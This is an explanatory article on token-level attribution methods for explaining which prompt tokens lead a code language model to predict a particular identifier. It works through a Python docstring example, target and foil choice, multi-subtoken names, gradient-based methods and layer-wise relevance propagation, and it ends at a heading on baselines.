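# Token-level attribution for the identifiers a code model predicts

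## How a code model predicts an identifier

A code language model is a neural network that continues source code. It receives text split into short pieces called tokens and returns, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The grammar of a programming language greatly narrows the choice of keywords and brackets, but it helps much less with identifiers, the names that programmers and library authors give to variables, arguments, functions and types. The right identifier usually depends on something written elsewhere in the file.

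Token-level attribution gives each input token a score for its contribution to one prediction. The result is a table of scores or a copy of the source code coloured by score. Researchers often read it alongside attention maps and layer-by-layer decodings of the model's internal vectors. How well these displays explain why the model chose a name depends on what the model does between reading the text and making the prediction.

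### The running example

The following Python prompt breaks off after the third `:param`.

```python
def f(self, load, size, files, last):
    """document string example

    :param load: performance analysis
    :param size: pattern design
    :param
```

The text after the triple quotes is a docstring, the description that Python programmers put at the top of a function. In this style each line names one argument and describes it, and the lines follow the order of the definition. The docstring has dealt with `load` and `size`, so the next token should be `files`. (`self` is the customary first argument of a Python method, and docstrings leave it out.)

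The layout comes from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), which used similar prompts to test a method for finding the parts of a network that produce a given behaviour. The four argument names appear in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024), which also gives the rule that the right answer is the next name in the definition after the most recently documented one. That study used a four-layer toy model that picked the right name only 60 to 65 percent of the time, so it analysed just the prompts on which the model succeeded.

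The prompt is short enough to list the tokens that could matter.

| Tokens | Why the prediction might depend on them |
|---|---|
| `files` in the definition | The only place where the answer occurs |
| `size` in the definition, and the comma after it | They come directly before the answer |
| `size` in the docstring | The most recently documented name |
| `load`, in both places | With `size`, it shows that the docstring follows the definition's order |
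| `last` | Also undocumented, hence a rival answer |
| The three `:param` markers | They make an argument name likely, and they can be counted |
| "performance analysis", "pattern design" | No obvious reason; a high score here would need explaining |

A model could predict `files` by more than one procedure. It could find the last documented name in the definition and take the next argument. It could count the `:param` lines and take the third argument after `self`. Or it could rule out the names already documented and prefer the earlier of the two that remain. If `size` in the docstring is replaced with an unrelated word, the first procedure fails, but the second still gives `files` because the number of `:param` lines is unchanged. A correct completion is consistent with all three procedures, and telling them apart requires experiments on the model's internal vectors.

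### From text to a probability

A tokenizer splits code into tokens before the network processes it. Most tokenizers build their vocabulary by merging character sequences that often occur together. *TokDrift* (2025) points out that these merges follow frequency and ignore the programming language's grammar, so they sometimes split an identifier at an arbitrary point. The pieces of a split identifier are called subtokens. *On the Effect of Token Merging on Pre-trained Models for Code* (2025) gives an example where the split follows word boundaries, with `getUserDetails` becoming `get`, `User` and `Details`. *TokEval* (2026) defines identifier fragmentation as the share of programmer-defined identifiers, weighted by how often they occur, that need more than one token. The four names in the running example are common English words that a typical tokenizer represents with one token each, so the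 example does not yet raise the problem of scoring a name split into several tokens.

A space before a name can also change how it is tokenized. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, observe that tokenizers tend to merge a space into the word after it, so " Ralph" may be one token while "Ralph" without the space becomes "R" and "alph". Putting `self` directly after the opening bracket is therefore useful, because the other four names then have a space before them in both the definition and the docstring, and each is tokenized the same way.

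The network is a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, and it generates text from left to right. The formulas here follow *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), with small changes of notation. A lookup table, the embedding matrix, turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers. The model then carries one vector per position through a stack of $L$ layers. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result to them. The vector at position $t$ after layer $l$, written $x_t^l$, is the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added at that position. This running sum is called the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, according to Elhage and colleagues.

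A layer has two parts, and only the first, attention, moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices and so obtains a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To compute its output at position $t$, it takes the dot product of the query at $t$ with the key at each position $j$ up to and including $t$, and turns these numbers into weights that sum to one:

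$$a_{t,j} = \frac{\exp\left(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}{\sum_{m \le t} \exp\left(q_t \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}, \qquad \text{output}_t = \Big(\sum_{j \le t} a_{t,j}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

Here $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $W_O$ is a fourth learned matrix, which maps the result back to the size of the residual stream. $a_{t,j}$ is the attention weight that position $t$ gives to position $j$. Queries and keys determine where a head takes information from, while values and $W_O$ determine what information it takes and the form in which that information arrives. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable. Attention maps show only the first, which causes much of the trouble with them.

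The second part of a layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network). At each position separately, it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. Modern models also rescale the vector before each part, a step the formulas here leave out.

After the last layer comes the output matrix $W_U$, also known as the unembedding matrix, with one column per vocabulary token. The dot product of the final vector with the column for token $w$ is that token's logit $z_w$, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

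$$p(w) = \frac{\exp(z_w)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u)}$$

Suppose the vocabulary contained only `files`, `last` and `size`, with logits of 12, 11 and 9. The probabilities would be about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Subtracting 9 from all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. The logit for `files` is 1 higher than the logit for `last`, so `files` is about 2.7 times as likely.

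The condition $j \le t$ in the attention formula is the causal mask, which prevents any position from taking information from a later one. The mask lets the model predict at every position in one pass, using the vector at position $t$ to predict token $t+1$. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) found that predictions at every position confused the non-experts in its workshop, who expected one only at the end of the text. The offset between a vector's position and the token it is used to predict also makes tables easy to misread by one row. In the running example, the model predicts `files` from the vector at the final `param`, and uses the vector at `files` in the definition to predict the comma after it.

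The mask also limits what each vector can contain. At `files` in the definition, the stream may hold information about `load` and `size`, which come before it, but not about the docstring, which comes after. Any comparison the model makes between the two lists of names must therefore happen at positions inside the docstring.

### Code after the cursor

A programmer who edits a file usually has code below the cursor as well as above it. *Green AI* (2026) distinguishes left-to-right completion, in which the model has only the preceding text, from fill-in-the-middle completion, in which it also has the text that follows, and describes the second as closer to how people work in an editor. Because a causal mask lets each position use only earlier tokens, Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, rearranged the training data and left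 the architecture unchanged. They cut documents at random into a prefix, a middle and a suffix, moved the middle to the end, and put a special marker token in front of each part. They trained models of eight sizes, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with and without rearranged documents, and both kinds were equally good at left-to-right prediction.

To complete code at the cursor, the editor sends the prefix, the suffix, and then the marker that opens the middle, and the model continues from there. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) uses the same order and describes it as a common template. In such a prompt, "earlier" means earlier in the model's input, which may well be later in the file.

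This changes which tokens are candidates for attribution. Suppose that the function body, below the unfinished docstring, contains the call `open(files)`. The definition is then no longer the only place where the answer occurs, and a table that covers only the code above the cursor may miss the token that mattered. The marker tokens also occupy positions and can receive scores. The order of the parts matters too, because the same file with the cursor in the same place produces different internal vectors in each order. Bavarian and colleagues also trained with the suffix before the prefix, mainly because an editor can then reuse more of its earlier computation as the user types. In that order, the vector at `files` in the definition can contain information about the function body, which is impossible when the prefix comes first.

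*Are you going to finish that?* (2026) notes that people also stop typing halfway through a name. If the prompt ends in `:param fi`, the right continuation is `les`, so the attribution has to explain `les` rather than the single token for `files`.

### Four questions that tables answer

Tables about a prediction tend to look alike, with tokens along one side and coloured numbers in the cells. They answer different questions.

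| Question | Kind of table | A possible finding in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Which input tokens change the output? | Input attribution | Changing `size` in the docstring lowers the logit of `files` |
| Where does a head take information from? | Attention map | At the final `param`, one head gives most of its weight to `files` in the definition |
| What does a layer's vector decode to? | Logit lens | After the third layer, the vector at the final `param` ranks `files` first |
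| Which components raise the logit? | Direct logit attribution | A head in the last layer adds more to the logit of `files` than any other component |

The first question is about the text. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, limits input attribution to what the model used and leaves open how the model processed it. The last question is about the model's internal computation. The final vector is the sum of what every head and MLP layer has added, so the logit is also a sum, with a term for each component. The logit lens applies the output matrix to a vector from an earlier layer, as if the computation had stopped there. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the resulting series of tables as an "evolution of belief". I think this description needs much more care, which Lincroft and colleagues take when they say that the decoding shows information present in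 a vector, and that later layers may overwrite that information or never use it.

The answers can differ for the same token. If the model works by finding the last documented name in the definition, `size` in the docstring has a large effect on the output and would rank near the top of an input attribution. Yet its role is to select an argument, and it need not directly raise the logit of `files`. The logit lens might not show it at all, since information that later layers use need not decode to a top-ranked token, as Lincroft and colleagues warn.

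### Two senses of "attends to"

People who write about language models often say that a model "attends to" a token. In the narrow sense, this means that some head, at some position, gives the token's position a large attention weight, which is a number the model computes on the way to its prediction. People also use the phrase loosely to mean that the prediction depends on the token, so changing the token would change the prediction.

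The attention a token receives is easily confused with its influence on later tokens. *TokenScope* (Esmaeili, 2026) presents an interactive tool for inspecting code generation. One of its measures, attention mass, adds up the attention weights that a generated token receives from the tokens generated after it and divides by a fixed number. The paper describes this measure as "how much a token continues to influence later decoding decisions", but the formula does not test for influence. The paper also calls attention alone an incomplete proxy for a model's decision-making, so the problem is probably one of wording, but a user who sees only the chart has no way of knowing that.

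The two senses differ mainly because the vector at a position soon holds information about other tokens as well as its own. At the first layer, the vector at the comma after `size` contains only the comma's embedding and perhaps some information about position. Suppose that a first-layer head at that comma gives a weight of 0.9 to `size`, one place to the left, and copies its identity to the comma, and that a second-layer head at the final `param` gives a weight of 0.8 to the comma. The second head's attention map then shows a high weight at the comma and almost none at `size`, but the information it moved was about `size`, and replacing that name would change the result. These weights are invented, but the mixing is general. Elhage and colleagues believe that part of the residual stream at a position is often reserved for information about other tokens, and Bau Lab gives the same mixing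 as the reason raw attention weights do not trace a prediction back to the input.

An attention head multiplies each value vector by its attention weight, so the vector's length matters as well as the weight. A weight of 0.8 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes less to the head's output than a weight of 0.2 on one of length 3. Ferrando and colleagues describe methods that correct for this by measuring the weighted vectors.

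A token can also affect the output by changing where a head attends. If information about `size` in the docstring reaches the final `param` in an early layer, it becomes part of the query that a later head computes there, and it may shift that head's weight from `last` to `files`. The later head's attention map then shows a high weight on `files` but may show none on `size`, even though `size` caused the shift.

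## Choosing which prediction to explain

An attribution method needs a single number to explain, called the target, before it can score any input token. The question "why did the model predict `files`?" doesn't specify that number, so the analyst has to choose a position, a token and a quantity to measure there. A different choice can change the ranking of all the input tokens.

### Four possible targets

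For a predicted token $w$ and an alternative token $f$, called the foil, there are four usual candidates.

| Target | Formula |
|---|---|
| Logit | $z_w$ |
| Probability | $p(w) = \exp(z_w) / \sum_u \exp(z_u)$ |
| Log-probability | $\log p(w) = z_w - \log \sum_u \exp(z_u)$ |
| Logit difference | $z_w - z_f = \log \frac{p(w)}{p(f)}$ |

Adding a constant $c$ to every logit changes the raw logits but not the probabilities, because the factor $e^c$ cancels in the softmax. An input token that only raises all the logits by 2 favours no name over another, yet it gets a score of 2 if the attribution explains the raw logit. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) concludes from this that a single logit is meaningless on its own. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on an image classifier.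 It computes a quantity from a late layer, multiplies it by 10 and adds it to every logit, which changes the logit-based attributions but not the probabilities. Nobody modifies a code model in this way, but the usual training loss depends only on probabilities, so it does nothing to remove a shift that all the logits share.

The running example shows how far the four targets can disagree. Suppose the vocabulary consists of `files`, `last`, `size` and a line break, with logits of 12, 11, 9 and 5. The table shows how much each target falls after one edit to the prompt. All the numbers are invented.

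| Edit | New logits | Logit of `files` | Probability | Log-probability | Logit difference, `files` minus `last` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove `self` | 10, 9, 7, 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replace the third `:param` | 4, 3, 1, 5 | 8 | 0.46 | 1.07 | 0 |
| Replace `size` in the docstring | 11, 12, 9, 5 | 1 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 2 |

The raw logit ranks `self` above the docstring's `size`, although removing `self` changes no probability. Probability and log-probability do not have this problem, but they give `:param` and `size` nearly the same score. Only the logit difference distinguishes `:param`, which makes an argument name likely, from `size`, which helps to select the name.

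Another weakness of probability is that it hardly changes near 0 or 1. A rise from 0.001 to 0.01 adds only 0.009 to the probability but 2.3 to the log-probability. Near 1, the log-probability also flattens, but the logit difference does not. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) shows that gradients of logits and gradients of probabilities can lead to opposite conclusions about the same activation. If an activation changes all the logits at the same rate, it does not change any probability, however large that rate is.

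### Why a name, and why this name

The log-probability mixes two questions, and simple algebra separates them. Let $N$ be the set of argument names and $P(N)$ the sum of their probabilities. Then

$$\log p(w) = \log P(N) + \log \frac{p(w)}{P(N)}$$

The first term concerns why the model predicts a name here at all, and the second why it predicts this name. In the invented table, replacing `:param` cuts $P(N)$ from almost 1 to 0.34, but the share of $P(N)$ that goes to `files` stays at 0.71. Replacing `size` barely changes $P(N)$ but cuts that share from 0.71 to 0.26.

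Comparing the predicted name with a single foil is a simpler way to ask the second question. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) introduced this method, called contrastive attribution, to language models. In its example, GPT-2 continues the prompt "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary attribution gives the highest score to "from", because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing". The highest score moves to "dog" when the foil is "crying", and to "stop" when it is "walking". Both foils also end in "-ing", so the evidence for that ending largely cancels out.

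They adapted three existing methods by putting the difference between two outputs where each method had used one output. For the method that erases a token and measures the change, the score of input token $i$ becomes

$$S_i = \big(z_w - z_f\big)(x) - \big(z_w - z_f\big)(x_{\neg i})$$

where $x_{\neg i}$ is the input with token $i$ zeroed out. The last column of the invented table follows this formula, with an edit in place of the erasure. A positive score can mean that the token raises the predicted name, lowers the foil or does both.

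Yin and Neubig tested the idea on pairs of English sentences in which one word determines whether the grammar is correct. They wrote rules to mark the token that determines the correct word, such as "teenagers" when the choice is between "themselves" and "herself". Overall, contrastive scores agreed with these marks better than ordinary scores, which sometimes did no better than random scores. For most methods, the advantage of contrastive scores grew with the distance between that token and the prediction. This is encouraging for code, where a name may be defined many lines above its use, though the experiment contained no code.

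Their user study gives weaker support. Ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4 percent of the time with no explanation, 64.0 percent with an ordinary gradient-based explanation and 65.6 percent with its contrastive version. The last difference is statistically significant but small. When GPT-2's own choice was wrong, students given contrastive explanations were right only 52.3 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

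### Choosing a foil

The foil determines which evidence the table can show. Yin and Neubig grouped thousands of foils by the explanations each produced, and related foils tended to end up in the same group. For the target "he", for example, "she", "her" and "hers" formed one group. In code, if the target is `files`, using a line break as the foil would mostly highlight the tokens that indicate a name comes next, while using another argument would highlight the tokens that indicate which name.

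A good foil for an identifier (the alternative it is compared with) is another name in scope at the same point. In a language with declared types, the foil should also have the same type, since otherwise the attribution scores may only explain why the model predicted a name of that type. It should split into subtokens in a comparable way, so that the two names are alternatives at the same token position.

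In the running example, both `last` and `size` meet these conditions. With `last` as the foil, the table concerns the order of the two undocumented arguments, while with `size` it concerns why the model does not repeat a name that the docstring has already covered. Both tables are worth computing. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021), an earlier study of text classifiers, also handled one foil at a time and left combinations of foils to future work.

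Real failures seldom provide such clear pairs. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains errors on standard benchmarks by attributing the logit of the wrong token minus the logit of a correct one. Four language models proposed where each output first went wrong, and human annotators checked the proposals on which at least two models agreed. For the correct token, or foil, the researchers used the highest-ranked alternative that led to a correct answer when substituted. They also required a logit difference above 1, partly because a change of numerical precision can shift logits by about 0.5. The gap of exactly 1 between `files` and `last` would just miss this threshold. Of 270 failures by the small model Qwen3-0.6B on EvalPlus, a coding benchmark, only 19.6 percent yielded a usable pair.

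In one of their coding cases, a function must return the even digits between `a` and `b`, whichever is larger. After `range`, the model wrote `(a` where a correct program needed `(min`. The attribution gave a high score to an earlier `(a`, which the researchers classed as irrelevant, and the larger Qwen3-8B relied on that token much less. The foil `(min` is right for explaining the bug because it is the fix. It is less suited to explaining the choice of a name, because `min` is a built-in function and `a` is an argument, so the contrast also covers whether to call a function at all.

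### Names of several subtokens

Many identifiers do not fit into one token. Suppose that at some point in a file a model gives the subtoken `max` a probability of 0.6. With `max` in place, it gives `_len` a probability of 0.3 and `_size` a probability of 0.5. These numbers are invented. The chain rule multiplies them:

$$P(\texttt{max\_len}) = 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18, \qquad P(\texttt{max\_size}) = 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.30$$

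A table for the first subtoken explains the factor of 0.6 that both names share, so it contains no information about the choice between them. The names first differ at the next subtoken, where the right target is the logit difference between `_len` and `_size`. This difference is $\log(0.3/0.5) \approx -0.51$, which equals the log-ratio of the names' full probabilities, 0.18 and 0.30.

For a name with subtokens $s_1, \dots, s_n$ after a prompt $x$, the general rule is

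$$\log P(s_1, \dots, s_n \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p(s_k \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{k-1})$$

Log-probability turns the product of an identifier's token probabilities into a sum, so an analyst can attribute each term separately and add up the scores that each prompt token receives. When the model predicts `_len` in `max_len`, however, `max` is part of the input and may take a large share of the score. That share belongs in a separate column because it reflects how the name continues, rather than which parts of the prompt led the model to the name.

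Two recent methods score a whole span directly. *DeltaTrace* (2026) keeps the target span fixed, scores each of its tokens given the ones before it, and compares the span's score under the original prompt with its score when selected prompt tokens are masked. The signed contributions of the masked tokens add up to the difference. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares the probability of a whole response under the full prompt with its probability when one prompt token's value is left open but its position is kept. Either method could treat `max_len` as one target, but explaining why the model did not write `max_size` would still require a foil.

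The chain-rule product of 0.18 is the probability that the text continues with `max` and `_len`, which includes continuations such as `max_len_total`. To score exactly `max_len`, the analyst must also multiply by the probability that the next token ends the name, for instance with a comma or a bracket. Each extra subtoken multiplies the score by a factor of at most 1, so a longer name may score lower partly because it is split into more subtokens.

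Long names are also harder to predict. In *Guiding Language Models of Code with Global Context using Monitors*, Agrawal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested five models, ranging from the 350-million-parameter CodeGen to OpenAI's text-davinci-003, on 10,538 places in Java code where a field or method name follows a dot. For every model, the share of next identifiers predicted correctly fell sharply as the names needed more subtokens. About 37 percent of the methods in the test contained at least one name that took four or more subtokens on average across the models' tokenizers. The researchers suggest that long names are harder because they take more steps to predict and because they are rare, but the result does not show how much each contributes.

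Their remedy, monitor-guided decoding, uses a program analyser to find the names that are valid after the dot and blocks every token that could not begin or continue one of them. This raised the share of correct predictions for names in the most fragmented group by a relative 21 to 28 percent. Blocking tokens also matters for the choice of target, because it raises the probabilities of the remaining tokens but leaves the logit difference between two permitted tokens unchanged.

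These models are now old, so the result is mainly of historical interest. The closest newer figures come from *TokDrift* (2025), which rewrote programs without changing their behaviour, for example by switching names from one capitalisation style to another, and counted how often a model's answer flipped between correct and incorrect. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, 10.6 percent of answers flipped when the rewriting changed how at least one name split into subtokens, compared with 6.6 percent when it did not. The way a name splits therefore still mattered for a much stronger model, but these figures do not show how accuracy varies with the number of subtokens.

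### Matching the text and the model's output

The target must be the token that would occur at that point in the text. In the running example this is usually `files` with a leading space, which has a different logit from `files` without one. A stray space at the end of the prompt changes which of the two the model should predict. Punctuation can also share a token with part of a name. TokDrift gives the example of `.factorial`, which is split into `.factor` and `ial`, whereas adding a space after the dot produces one token for the dot and one for the whole name. The foil must have the same form as the target, because comparing `files` with a leading space to `last` without one partly measures the effect of the space.

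The analyst must also decide whether to score the programmer's name or the model's. Suppose the file contains `max_len` but the model, always taking its most probable token, writes `max_size`. Scoring `max_size` explains what the model did, while scoring `max_len` shows which tokens supported the programmer's choice. The difference between the two scores shows why the model preferred `max_size`.

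An attribution score for the identifier in the file can explain tokens that the model would not have generated. If the file contains `max_len` but the model's first choice was `limit`, the analyst has to insert `max` before measuring `_len`. The result correctly describes how the model behaves after `max`, but it does not explain the completion that a user saw.

### From subtokens to identifiers and syntax-tree nodes

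Programmers read names, so a table of subtokens usually needs grouping. Let $A_{i,k}$ be the score of input token $i$ for the $k$-th subtoken of the predicted name. The score of a whole input identifier $I$ is then

$$A_I = \sum_{i \in I} \sum_{k=1}^{n} A_{i,k}$$

Summing the scores of a name's pieces preserves the total when the scores are signed and additive, but it can hide opposing scores. If one piece scores 0.8 and the next scores −0.7, the name gets 0.1 and looks unimportant. Scores from methods that return only positive magnitudes cannot cancel, but names with many pieces tend to get higher sums. Each occurrence of a name should keep its own score. In the running example, `size` in the definition and `size` in the docstring may have different roles, and adding their scores would erase the distinction that the table is meant to test.

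Grouping tokens by syntax requires matching their boundaries to those of syntax units. Esmaeili's TokenScope parses the generated code into a syntax tree, whose nodes represent units such as names, expressions and statements. A node is a candidate for a token if it contains the token or if the token overlaps the node's start or end. When several nodes qualify, the tool picks the one with the highest preset priority, with identifiers ranked above punctuation. Under this rule, the whole token `(a` from the earlier bug would count towards the name `a`. Users can view the results by token, expression, statement, line or block.

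TokenScope also reports the average confidence for each unit of code, where confidence means the probability of the generated token. For `max_len`, this average would be 0.45, but the probability of the whole name is 0.18. Averaging can also rank names in the wrong order. A name whose two subtokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 averages 0.5, ahead of a one-token name at 0.4, although the model is more than four times as likely to write the one-token name.

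The tool's structural analysis covers only Python and may fail on incomplete code, which is the normal state of a file during completion. The running example, for instance, stops inside an open docstring. Even if the docstring were closed, a Python parser would treat it as one string and put `size` and the `:param` markers in a single node, so the analyst would have to group this prompt's tokens by hand.

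## Scoring input tokens with gradients

A gradient measures how fast the target changes as the model's input changes. A token such as `size` can't change by a small amount, but its embedding can, so attribution methods take the gradient with respect to the embedding. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the gradient for every input token in one backward pass through the network.

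Let $F$ be the target, for example the logit of `files` minus the logit of `last`. Let $e_i$ be the embedding at position $i$ and $g_i = \partial F / \partial e_i$ the gradient there. Both vectors have $d$ entries, and an attribution method reduces them to one score per token. The two occurrences of `size` in the running example share a row of the embedding matrix, so the analyst must take the gradient at each position, because a gradient for the shared row would merge their scores.

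The function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ shows how the methods differ. Its value is 6 at the input $(2, 3)$ and 0 at the baseline $(0, 0)$, so the change to explain is 6.

### Gradient norm

The simplest score is the length of the gradient vector:

$$S_i = \lVert g_i \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k g_{i,k}^2}$$

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this length gives the largest effect that a small change of fixed size to the embedding can have on the target. The length measures sensitivity, but because it is never negative, it cannot separate tokens that support `files` from tokens that oppose it. For $f$, the gradient is $x_2 = 3$ with respect to $x_1$ and $x_1 = 2$ with respect to $x_2$, so each input's score is the other input's value.

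Their score for a chosen token explains that token's raw logit, including any shift that all the logits share. Using the logit difference instead takes no extra compute, since it also needs one backward pass.

Liu and colleagues tested their scores on six models from the LLaMA-3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 families. The models predicted the last word of English passages and translated from German. The researchers zeroed the top-scoring 5, 10 and 20 percent of tokens and measured how far the log-probability of the correct token fell. Gradient norms generally matched or beat the two more elaborate methods described next. But two variants that ignore the correct token matched or beat the variant that uses it. This kind of test therefore seems to favor scores that pick out tokens affecting the whole distribution, which need not be the tokens that separate `files` from `last`.

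### Input times gradient

Multiplying the gradient by the embedding gives a signed score:

$$S_i = e_i \cdot g_i = \sum_k e_{i,k}\, g_{i,k}$$

This is a linear estimate of how much the target would fall if the embedding shrank to zero. For $f$, the two scores are $2 \times 3 = 6$ and $3 \times 2 = 6$. Each is correct on its own, because setting either input to zero lowers $f$ from 6 to 0. But they add up to 12, twice the amount $f$ falls when both inputs are set to zero.

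Products like this occur throughout a transformer, because attention multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values. Suppose a head at the final `param` matches a query containing information about the docstring's `size` with a key containing information about the definition's `size`. Both occurrences are then factors of one product, and input times gradient credits each with the whole product. With three factors, it would count the same effect three times.

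The method can also miss an effect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the input scores zero even though raising it from 0 changed the output. Attention weights flatten in the same way. The derivative of a weight $a$ with respect to its own pre-softmax score is $a(1-a)$, which is 0.25 when the weight is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when it is 0.99. A head that puts nearly all its weight on `files` may therefore pass back almost no gradient to the tokens that caused it to do so.

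*Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (2023) compares input-times-gradient scores for five code models, including CodeGen and InCoder, with what programmers attended to. For the top five items, the overlap ranged from 29 to 51 percent by F1, which combines precision and recall. These figures measure how closely the scores match human judgement and don't establish whether the scores identify what the model relied on.

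### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, deals with both the double counting and the flat region. It moves the input in a straight line from a baseline $e'$ to the real embeddings $e$ and averages the gradient along the way:

$$S_i = (e_i - e'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_i}\big(e' + \alpha (e - e')\big)\, d\alpha$$

The path from $(0,0)$ to $(2,3)$ passes through the points $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The gradient of $f$ with respect to $x_1$ is $3\alpha$, which averages 1.5 along the path, so $x_1$ scores $2 \times 1.5 = 3$. The gradient with respect to $x_2$ is $2\alpha$, which averages 1, so $x_2$ scores $3 \times 1 = 3$. The scores sum to 6, the true change in $f$.

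If the integral is exact, the signed scores always sum to $F(e) - F(e')$, a property called completeness. In the flat example above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so the score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which is again the true change.

Scores that add up to the correct total do not show how the inputs combine. At $(2,3)$, the product $x_1x_2$ and the sum $1.5x_1 + x_2$ both equal 6, and integrated gradients assigns 3 to each input in both cases. But setting $x_1$ to zero reduces the product to 0 and the sum to 3. From these scores alone, a reader can't tell whether two tokens each contribute half of an effect or must both be present to produce it.

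Completeness also doesn't determine how to divide the total among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients with a method that changes one input at a time and averages over all orders. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives the whole change of 1 to $x_1$, while the other method gives each input half. They say that preferring one result to the other is somewhat subjective. They also argued that a short list of reasonable requirements singles out integrated gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the earlier paper's uniqueness claims, and they provide other sets of requirements that do single out the method. An analyst who accepts one of these sets still has to choose a baseline.

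### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the target's value at the output and passes it backwards, one layer at a time. Each unit divides the amount it receives, called relevance, among its inputs. If a unit computes a weighted sum $z_j = \sum_i w_{ji} x_i$, then input $i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\, x_i}{z_j}\, R_j$$

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. If two inputs contribute 8 and −3 to a sum of 5, for instance, a relevance of 5 divides into 8 and −3. At the input, a token's score is the sum of the relevances of its $d$ embedding numbers, so it too can be negative.

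A transformer contains operations that this rule does not cover. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived rules for them.

| Operation | What AttnLRP does with the relevance |
|---|---|
| Product of two numbers | Gives half to each |
| Non-linear function of one number in the MLP | Passes it on unchanged |
| Rescaling of a vector | Treats the scale factor as fixed and passes it on unchanged |
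| Softmax in attention | Approximates the function by a straight line and loses part of the relevance to a constant term |

For $f$, the product rule gives 3 and 3, as integrated gradients does. The rescaling rule matters because multiplying the vector that enters a rescaling step by a constant barely changes the output, so input times gradient assigns that vector a total near zero. According to Achtibat and colleagues, an ordinary linear approximation here loses about 99 percent of the relevance under common settings. Because of the softmax rule, AttnLRP scores need not sum exactly to the target.

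*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes an efficient implementation that multiplies the input by a modified gradient. It needs one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients needs one for each step along the path.

| Method | Signed? | Scores for $x_1 x_2$ at $(2,3)$ | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | No | 3 and 2 | 1 |
| Input times gradient | Yes | 6 and 6 | 1 |
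| Integrated gradients | Yes, if summed | 3 and 3 | One per step |
| AttnLRP | Yes | 3 and 3 | 1 |

Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods on the language model LLaMa 2-7b, which predicted the next word of Wikipedia text. They replaced tokens once from most to least relevant and once from least to most relevant, then measured the area between the two curves. AttnLRP scored 10.93, integrated gradients 4.05, input times gradient 0.18, and a random ranking about zero.

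*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a less favourable result. Its example is the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at $(2, 3, 4)$, which equals 24. Equal splitting gives the inputs scores of 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes $(x_1 x_2) x_3$, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$. Both groupings compute the same function, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives each input a score of 8 in either case.

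They also masked each token in turn and compared the change in the output with the attribution scores. For the text classifier BERT on movie-review sentences, the average correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for integrated gradients. CP-LRP, an older variant that treats attention weights as fixed, reached 0.52. On longer reviews, the two LRP variants scored almost the same, at 0.25 and 0.26.

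We can't safely conclude that CP-LRP is the better choice for identifiers, because neither study tested code. CP-LRP also holds attention weights fixed, so it gives a token no credit for changing where a head attends. If the docstring's `size` affects the prediction by directing a head to `files`, CP-LRP leaves out that effect.

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, applied AttnLRP to code generation to find which parts of a prompt influence the optimisation algorithms that a language model writes. They found that example code and the strategy instructions attached to it had the strongest influence. They took the magnitude of each signed score, normalised the magnitudes for each generated token and averaged them over the generated code. This works for comparing prompt sections, but the average doesn't show which input token supported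 a particular name, and the magnitudes don't show whether a token supported or opposed the output.

### Choosing a baseline

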